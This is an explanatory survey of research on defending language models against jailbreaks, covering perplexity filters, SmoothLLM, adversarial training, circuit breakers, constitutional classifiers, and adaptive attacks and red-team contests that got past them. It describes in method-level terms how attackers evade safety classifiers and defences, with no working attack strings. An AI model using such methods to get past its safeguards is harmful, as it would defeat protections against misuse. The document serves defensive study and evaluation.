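If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary text has a low perplexity because grammar and subject matter limit what can come next. The 2023 search usually produces gibberish, because it scores a suffix only by its effect on the answer and nearly all token sequences are gibberish. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a perplexity of 29,885 for suffixes from this search, which means that each token is, on average, about as hard to predict as a random draw from 30,000 equally likely tokens.

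Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in a standard collection of harmful requests. They also tried a version that checks ten tokens at a time, so that a long fluent prompt can't mask a short stretch of gibberish. On five open models, at most 1% of suffix attacks got past either filter. But the first filter also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions and the second 9%, with up to 16% flagged for one model. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many to reject outright and suggested checking flagged prompts more closely instead. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so the false alarms would mostly affect people whose prompts contain them.

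At first the filter also seemed to withstand an adaptive attack. Jain and colleagues changed the search to look for suffixes that were both effective and fluent, but putting more weight on fluency soon made the suffixes useless. At the highest weight that left them with any effect, only 20% got past the ten-token filter.

The gibberish turned out to come from a limit of the search. A month later, *AutoDAN* (2023) described a method for finding readable suffixes, which had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. A filter would have had to block more than 90% of harmless prompts to push the attack's success rate below 60%. The suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* were also fluent, with a median perplexity of 23. Perplexity filters therefore stop gibberish suffixes but can miss fluent ones that also work.

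Checking the model's answer avoids this problem, because a harmful answer is harmful however the attacker obtained it. *Logit-Gap Steering* also tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on the answers of 13 models. The success rate of the 2023 search fell from 64.7% to 8.5%, and that of the strongest fluent suffixes from 76.9% to 17.5%. The searches had targeted the models and not the classifier, so an attacker who knew about the classifier might do better. (Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a more elaborate defence of this general kind.)

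### Random changes to the prompt

Suffixes are also fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) replaced a random 10% of the characters in suffixes that had succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, and success fell below 1% on both models. The same changes affect ordinary requests much less, since a model can usually work out what a misspelled word was meant to be.

SmoothLLM uses this difference to defend a model. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each one and runs the model on all of them. A judge then decides which answers are harmful. If most are harmless, the user gets one of the harmless answers. This doesn't require knowing whether the prompt contains a suffix or where it is.

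Using several copies makes the result much more reliable. If each copy independently stops the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies do so is

sum over t from N/2 to N of C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

for an even N, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, one copy stops the attack 80% of the time, but ten copies stop it 99.4% of the time.

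To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that a suffix always fails once some number k of its characters have changed. Attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, so changing 10% of the prompt alters about nine characters of the suffix. If k is five, almost every copy will stop the attack. The guarantee does not cover a suffix that can survive nine changes.

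With more than six copies, SmoothLLM kept the 2023 search's success rate below 1% on both models. Even two copies cut it from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Success also fell to near zero for suffixes from Liao and Sun's generator and from a random search. SmoothLLM was given no examples of any of these suffixes, so it repairs the vulnerability to existing suffixes as a class. The defence typically runs the model at most 20 times per prompt, while the standard search runs it about 256,000 times to produce one suffix.

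Still, the defense can make a chatbot up to 20 times as expensive to run, which would discourage adoption, and the random changes also make ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues avoided most of the damage on an instruction-following test by having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote indicated it was safe.

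SmoothLLM protected less well against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request in ordinary language until another model complies. It only halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) likewise describes character changes as moderately robust against such attacks, with an unfavorable loss of usefulness. Another defense is to reword the whole prompt. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase suffix attacks on Vicuna, success fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. But the quality of ordinary answers fell by 10% to 15%, and one example showed that a white-box attacker could get a suffix through a different paraphrasing model.

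Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, their own defence, against an adaptive attack and found that the attack was no stronger than the ordinary one. A gradient search can't work directly through SmoothLLM's random character changes, so they attacked an approximation of the defence instead. The result is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack may have failed only because the approximation was poor. Chatbots had looked safe before 2023 for much the same reason, because the searches used to attack them were poor. The usual search doesn't select for suffixes that still work after some characters change, so their fragility, like their unreadability, may be a by-product of how researchers find them.

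### Training against suffixes

Adversarial training changes how the model responds to suffixes, whatever they look like. It was the standard repair for image classifiers but was at first too slow for language models, because finding a suffix takes thousands of runs of the model, while an attack on an image may take a single gradient step. Jain and colleagues therefore trained on harmful prompts written by people, but the suffix attack still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time.

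*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a faster method called R2D2. The researchers kept a pool of suffixes throughout training and improved a few of them at each step, so they rarely had to start a search from scratch. After each improvement, they updated the model to reduce two losses:

away loss = −log(1 − p(t | x))

toward loss = −log p(refusal | x)

Here x is a request with its suffix, and t is the agreeable opening that the suffix is meant to produce. The away loss is about 2.3 when the model gives t a probability of 90%, and about 0.1 when the probability is 10%. The toward loss trains the model to refuse instead. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

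The pool saves a great deal of computing. One suffix took about 20 minutes to find, and training used eight suffixes in each of 500 steps. Finding them all from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours, while all of R2D2 took 128.

The 2023 search succeeded 5.9% of the time when run directly on the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 31.8% on the Llama 2 chat model of the same size. R2D2 made the model more robust to every attack tested, but the gains were smaller for attacks unlike suffixes, including PAIR. It's less clear how much R2D2 reduced the model's usefulness. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and *HarmBench* compares this with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. A later paper gives 7.6 for what appears to be the same Mistral model, which would make the loss three times as large.

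*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) asks whether a developer has to train on suffixes as long as the attacker's. The researchers first analyzed a much simplified model with linear attention. They proved a limit on the error an attacker can cause, and the part of it that depends on suffix length grows with

(√(attack length) ÷ training length)⁴

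If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the developer needs to train on suffixes only twice as long to keep this term the same.

The researchers then trained five open chat models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the attack used the same search as the training, the ratio in the formula was strongly correlated with attack success on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes, which took 12 to 14 hours, was enough to cut the success of every suffix attack by at least 30%. Ordinary answers got somewhat worse but still met the low standard of being about as good as an older OpenAI model's.

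Most importantly, the training also protected models against suffixes from other methods. The success rates of Liao and Sun's generator and of AutoDAN, whose readable suffixes had defeated perplexity filters, fell to nearly zero in most cases. The models had trained only on suffixes from the 2023 search, so they must have learned something more general than to reject gibberish. Two other suffix searches were harder to stop. The researchers could still keep these searches' success rates to 50% or less on the models where training helped least predictably, but they concluded that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack.

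### Circuit breakers

Training against attacks requires a developer to guess which attacks to train on. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by targeting the internal activity a model needs to write a harmful answer. Any attack has to produce such an answer to succeed, so if training disrupts this activity, the attack should fail even if it gets past the refusal.

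They trained the model on two sets of text. One contained harmful answers, mostly without the requests that would lead to them, and the other contained ordinary conversations. Let a be the original model's activation at some point in the text and b the new model's activation at the same point. On harmful text, the training minimizes

max(0, cosine similarity of a and b)

If a is (3, 4), for example, the new model could bring this to zero with b = (4, −3), which is at right angles to a. As a result, a model that starts a harmful answer tends to become incoherent or stop. On ordinary text, the training minimizes the distance between a and b, which keeps the model's behaviour the same.

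The table gives attack success rates from the circuit-breaker paper for versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. TAP, an attack similar to PAIR, explores several rewordings at once. In the last row, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

| Attack | Mistral, ordinary training | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, ordinary training | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
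| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Suffix search | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| TAP | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Prewritten opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |

R2D2, which was trained on suffixes, resisted them slightly better than circuit breakers did, but it was much worse against every other attack in the table. Circuit breakers reduced the success of every attack without training on any of them. This supports the idea that different attacks share a final step that a developer can repair once. With circuit breakers, MT-Bench scores fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3.

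R2D2 gave harmful answers to 16.5% of plain requests but to only 7.8% of requests with suffixes. Apparently it had partly learned to treat the suffix itself as a reason to refuse, which would explain why its protection was so much weaker against attacks in ordinary language.

Stronger attacks soon cast doubt on the circuit-breaker results. In the original tests, attacks on the numbers that represent the input inside the model succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama 3. A month later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reported 100% success with an improved attack of this type, but noted that the result might not carry over to text. Huang and colleagues' suffix attack later succeeded 25% of the time against circuit breakers, ten times the original rate for suffixes on Llama 3.

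### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The most thorough outside test came in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argued that most researchers test defences on old attack strings, or on standard searches that ignore the defence, and that such tests reveal very little. They attacked 12 published defences with methods they expected to work well against each, including gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model and a public contest with more than 500 participants.

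Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, for example, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks did far better:

| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Over 95% |
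| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimization | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt harmful internal activity | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
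| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs an agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contest participants together succeeded in all of them.

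The results are weaker evidence about suffixes than the success rates suggest. Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injections, and only RPO and circuit breakers to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues used the 2023 suffix search only on RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. A language model trained with reinforcement learning wrote the attacks that succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers. That disproves the claim that circuit breakers stop attacks of any kind, but it doesn't show that they fail to stop suffixes.

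The study also measured whether an attacker could succeed, not how many resources the attack would need. Nasr and colleagues chose this deliberately because they think a defence provides no real security if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors. Jain and colleagues had argued in 2023 that attackers have limited budgets, so a defence that greatly increases the resources an attack needs is worth having. Each position seems reasonable for a different kind of attacker. The extra resources needed would discourage someone who is merely curious, but probably not a well-funded group that needs one answer. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

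By 2026, AI agents were improving the algorithms that search for suffixes, so a defence that withstands the 2023 algorithm may fail against newer ones.

### Learning from one example

If no fixed defence lasts, a developer can try to respond quickly to each new attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer can learn from a single successful example. The six kinds of jailbreak they used included PAIR, requests written in code, and conversations that gradually lead up to a harmful request, but none used an optimized suffix.

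For each kind of attack, Peng and colleagues gave a language model one successful example and had it generate about 1,000 imitations with other harmful goals. They used these to update five types of defence on three models, including GPT-4o. The best defence was a separate classifier that checks each prompt before it reaches the model. Training the classifier on the imitations cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240.

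A further test used variants of the attacks that the examples did not cover. If the example used a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed amount, the variant might use Morse code. The attacks' success rate on these variants fell by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

Adding all the imitations to the original training examples reduced the average success of attacks against the classifier from 12% to about 1.3% over both sets of attacks. Another of the five defences blocked text patterns written by a language model, which is close to using a list of known strings. It cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but its effectiveness fell much more on the variants than the classifier's did.

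So a few examples of a jailbreak technique can be enough to block most attacks that use it or a close variant. The experiment did not test whether examples of five kinds of jailbreak help to block a sixth. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know about the system could design new strategies to get around it, but they did not test such an attack.

Rapid response mainly defends against reuse. It can shorten the time in which an attacker can repeat a method that worked, but it can't stop the first success. This makes a universal attack much less useful if the harm requires many exchanges with the model, but only slightly less useful if a single answer is enough. The developer also has to notice the first success, which is difficult if the attacker keeps it secret.

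### Using transfer to detect attacks

The transfer of attacks between models can also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposed trying each prompt on a very small model first. If an attack on the large model also works on the small one, the small model's answers will reveal it before the large model writes anything.

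In their system, a draft model with about 125 million parameters writes 20 answers to the prompt, and Llama Guard 2 checks each one. If more than 15% (at least four) are unsafe, the system blocks the prompt. The answers are poorly written, but this doesn't matter because the user never sees them.

The attack doesn't have to transfer reliably for this to work. Suppose it produces an unsafe draft 30% of the time, and a harmless prompt does so 1% of the time. If the drafts were independent, the system would block the attack about 89% of the time and the harmless prompt less than 0.01% of the time. (Real drafts of the same prompt resemble one another, so the true difference would be smaller.)

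Cai and colleagues tested the system with attacks on three much larger models, two of them with at least 70 billion parameters. Suffixes from the 2023 search transferred to the draft models up to 88% of the time. A second attack, AutoDAN (a different method from the AutoDAN described earlier), mostly transferred less than 20% of the time. The system also helped more against the attack that transferred more often. Compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt, it missed 57% fewer suffix attacks but only 7.74% fewer AutoDAN attacks.

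The detection method judged 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as Llama Guard 2 alone, compared with 88% for a perplexity filter. It was also much faster than waiting for the large model's answer. For AutoDAN attacks on Llama 3, detection took less than a second instead of 101.6 seconds.

Cai and colleagues' transfer experiments compared attacks with harmless prompts, so they can't show whether tiny models share the flaws of large ones or just lack safety training in general. A very small model may refuse so little that it would have answered the harmful request without a suffix. The defence works in both cases, but only a shared flaw would help explain why suffixes transfer.

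Cai and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but did not run one. They argue that an attacker would struggle to search on both models at once, because the models divide text into different tokens. This is little reassurance, because the defence has little to detect when a suffix doesn't transfer, and many of Meade and colleagues' suffixes didn't. Draft models do make wide transfer a disadvantage for the attacker, because the strings that work on the most models are the easiest to catch.

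### Are suffixes closed off as a class?

Suffixes from the 2023 search are now fairly easy to stop. Perplexity filters, SmoothLLM, R2D2 and circuit breakers all held their success rate to about 11% or less. Suppressing the attention that suffixes attract did the same in one small model. But filters rely on the suffixes being gibberish, and SmoothLLM relies on small changes breaking them. Both traits may come from the search rather than from the flaw that suffixes exploit. Training on gibberish suffixes also stopped readable ones, which is better evidence that the two kinds share a flaw.

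These repairs still don't stop every adversarial suffix. The suffix search succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, and two other searches still sometimes succeeded against models trained on short suffixes. SmoothLLM and R2D2 had some of the best results against suffixes, but Nasr and colleagues did not test them, so neither faced the strongest adaptive attacks. A developer can reasonably expect to stop suffixes made without knowledge of the defence, but not every suffix that a determined attacker could find.

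Defenses against suffixes mostly do not stop other attacks. The experiments with short suffixes give the clearest evidence, because they varied the amount of protection. PAIR succeeded 84% of the time on Vicuna without adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. If PAIR exploited only the flaw that suffixes exploit, training on longer suffixes should have kept reducing its success. It didn't, which suggests that PAIR also relies on something else. It may, for example, reword a request until it no longer looks harmful.

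Another attack, DeepInception, hides the request in a story within a story. Training Vicuna on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack's success rate from 76% to zero, although DeepInception contains no suffix and reads as ordinary language. If attacks stopped by the same repair exploit the same flaw, then DeepInception exploits the same flaw as suffixes, while PAIR exploits at least partly different ones. Flaws therefore don't correspond neatly to types of attack, and a developer can't tell from an attack's form whether an existing repair will stop it.

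## 2025–2026: Universal jailbreaks as a test of deployed safeguards

No known defence stops every attack, so companies that run public chatbots have to decide which failures matter most. Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the government institute that tests their systems have focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests in a forbidden domain such as biological weapons.

A jailbreak can be universal even if it works on only one system. An optimized suffix can be a universal jailbreak, but most attacks on deployed systems take other forms. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people experienced in attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used methods such as role play, prompt injection and suffixes.

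### Why a series of answers matters more than one

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why Anthropic chose this criterion. They argue that a chatbot gives a non-expert serious help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon only if its answers are specific, cover the great majority of the questions that come up along the way, and are reliable, because a non-expert can't check them. An attack that needs fresh work for every question is much less useful for this than one that works for the whole series.

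Suppose a project has ten steps and fails unless the chatbot gives a detailed answer at each one. If an attack has an independent 60% chance of working on each question, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. At 95%, it is about 60%. Sharma and colleagues use a model that also gives some value to partial answers, and estimate that their safeguards could still reduce the help available for long projects by several orders of magnitude. They call the model illustrative. The real reduction is probably smaller, because an attack that works on one question is more likely to work on the next, and an attacker can try a second attack where the first one failed.

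Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since an attack that answers only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection is fair when attackers already have most of the knowledge and lack only one or two answers. The criterion best fits a novice attacker with a long project.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

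Anthropic's main defence against universal jailbreaks is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check a conversation for harmful content. Their training starts from a "constitution", a list of written rules for what is allowed. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but prohibit helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Other steps translate and rephrase them or put them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also composes new attacks. Harmless requests from contractors help keep the classifiers from blocking too much. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new training data.

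The first version had two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. After every token the chatbot wrote, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each safeguard contributed, using a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to 16% of these prompts, and one with ordinary safety training to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers were low because many attackers had changed the questions so much that even an unprotected model gave no harmful answer.

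### Paying people to break the system

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 participated actively and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to make one jailbreak work on ten questions, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that an unprotected model would give.

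None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report answered more than five. Many of the best reports exploited the grading instead of the classifiers, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing answers so long that their length earned them points.

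The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week and challenged people to jailbreak it through eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but then four participants did. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

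The challenge was easier than real misuse in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the system. Even so, the result shows that thousands of hours of testing can miss a universal jailbreak.

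### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two kinds of attack that beat the first version. Both worked because one classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the answer, and the two could each look harmless alone but be harmful together. The researchers therefore replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and answer together while the model generates the answer.

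This made the safeguards about 50% more expensive, so they looked for ways to save computing power. One was to have a cheap classifier check everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a better one. Another was to use a linear probe, which calculates the chance of harm from the chatbot's own internal activity:

chance of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the model's activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the chatbot already computes its activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

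Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult, because the training labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them becomes harmful. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give these sentences a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

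weight at position t = exp(zₜ) ÷ sum over all positions s of exp(zₛ)

where z is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens. If the scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 4, the third gets more than 99.9% of the weight. The probe can then treat the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses both scores together to decide whether to stop the answer. In the table comparing the systems, an attack counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

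| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Attackers' queries | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The final system is much cheaper to run and refuses only about one request in 2,000. Its improvement in security is less certain. It had one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries. At the first system's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the lower number could be partly luck.

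No participant found a jailbreak that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions. But experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### A repair with its own shared flaws

In one sense, these classifiers repair a whole class of vulnerabilities rather than individual ones. Sharma and colleagues tested their improved version on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from its training data, including some entirely new ones. The system refused more than 95% of the attempts.

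But the classifiers are also language models and can have flaws of their own. Zhu and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, attacked the company's deployed classifiers with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search that needs no access to a system's inner workings. A single run produced 135 strings. The researchers added one of them, chosen at random, to each of 25 harmful biology prompts. Depending on the chatbot, between 92% and 100% of the resulting conversations got past the classifier.

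These strings resemble universal suffixes, but they target a classifier rather than the chatbot's own tendency to refuse. Many of them probably exploit the same weakness. They worked on three different Claude models, but the same classifier checked all three, so this isn't evidence that the models share a flaw. When a company uses one safeguard for several products, a flaw in it affects all of them.

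Combining different safeguards should help, because an attacker then has to find one string that defeats them all. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that the combination stopped more attacks.

Jailbreaks that get past strong safeguards can also make a model's answers less useful, but this effect is getting weaker as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues tested two elaborate attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Across all the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. With the automatically found strings, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that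 developers not count on this loss when they argue that a model is safe.

### Government tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Jailbreaking took more effort than before, at least for the best-protected systems. The institute compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on the first model, but had to develop a new one for the second, which took more than seven hours.

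This progress was very uneven. In one example from Davies, who works at the institute, jailbreaking a model took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute found that more capable models were not much harder to attack, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success. It attributes most of the differences to how much work each developer put into safeguards.

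In 2026, according to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

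### Comparing developers on the same attacks

The institute mostly doesn't name the models it compares, but FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, launched in July 2026, does. It counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. These can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 attacks at random and had one experienced attacker put together another 500. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, they tried it on the full set of 72.

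| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist |

The researchers also found none for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which they had tested two weeks earlier.

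Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 6.3% of random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of expert attacks. On Gemini, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. But both kinds of attack tended to do best in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The researchers conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not find new kinds. That is plausible, but two attacks could succeed in the same domains for different reasons.

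Many of the expert attacks also transferred between models, although the expert had not tailored them to either one. Of the 500 attacks, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so at least 116 must have been universal on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. This supports the idea that one attack can still defeat several companies' products when their safeguards are weak, even though optimized suffixes have mostly transferred poorly to recent commercial models.

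*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, overstates the full report's findings by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. The report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain.

The 75% criterion may also have excluded some attacks that worked on at least 75% of requests, because the automated judge missed 23.6% of the answers that people considered successful jailbreaks. If it missed them evenly, an attack that always worked would score only about 76%. The misses can't have been even, though, because so many attacks passed on Grok.

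### What finding nothing can show

If a share q of all possible attacks in the collection were universal, the chance that 1,000 random ones would include none of them is

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰

If 0.3% of attacks were universal, the probability of finding none in a random sample of 1,000 would be about 5%. Finding none is therefore good evidence that fewer than 0.3% are universal. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so there could still be a very large number of universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert attacks add evidence, but they can't be used in this calculation because they are not a random sample.

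The $14,000 figure has the same limitation. It estimates what an attacker would spend searching at random with FAR.AI's tools, and a better method might cost much less. The leaderboard excludes all methods that adapt to the model under attack, including the 2023 suffix search and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them on so many cases would cost too much. FAR.AI describes a good result as a minimum standard, not a certificate of safety.

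GPT-5.5 shows how much the method matters. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was universal on it, while the UK institute's experts had needed six hours to find one that was. (OpenAI updated the safeguards between the two tests, which may also have contributed.)

AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models check every apparent success. Fixed attacks that disguised the request almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies, and the strongest of these succeeded against Opus 4.8 on roughly 11% of requests. This is consistent with the leaderboard's finding, because such attacks must be worked out anew for each request, but it shows that a model with no known universal jailbreak can still give many harmful answers.

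### A jailbreak that led to a withdrawal

In June 2026, a jailbreak that Anthropic did not consider universal contributed to the withdrawal of two of its leading models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models everywhere.

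According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to use Fable 5 that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. These accounts are hard to reconcile, since an attack that unlocks all of a model's abilities in a domain would normally count as universal.

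The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports. Fable 5 returned on July 1, and the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes the jailbreak as fixed. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, so its good leaderboard result applies to the repaired system, not the one Anthropic released in June.

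The argument for focusing on universal jailbreaks is also weaker for hacking than for biological weapons. Someone making a biological weapon may need correct answers at every step, but a hacker could do serious damage with one working exploit and can test it immediately.
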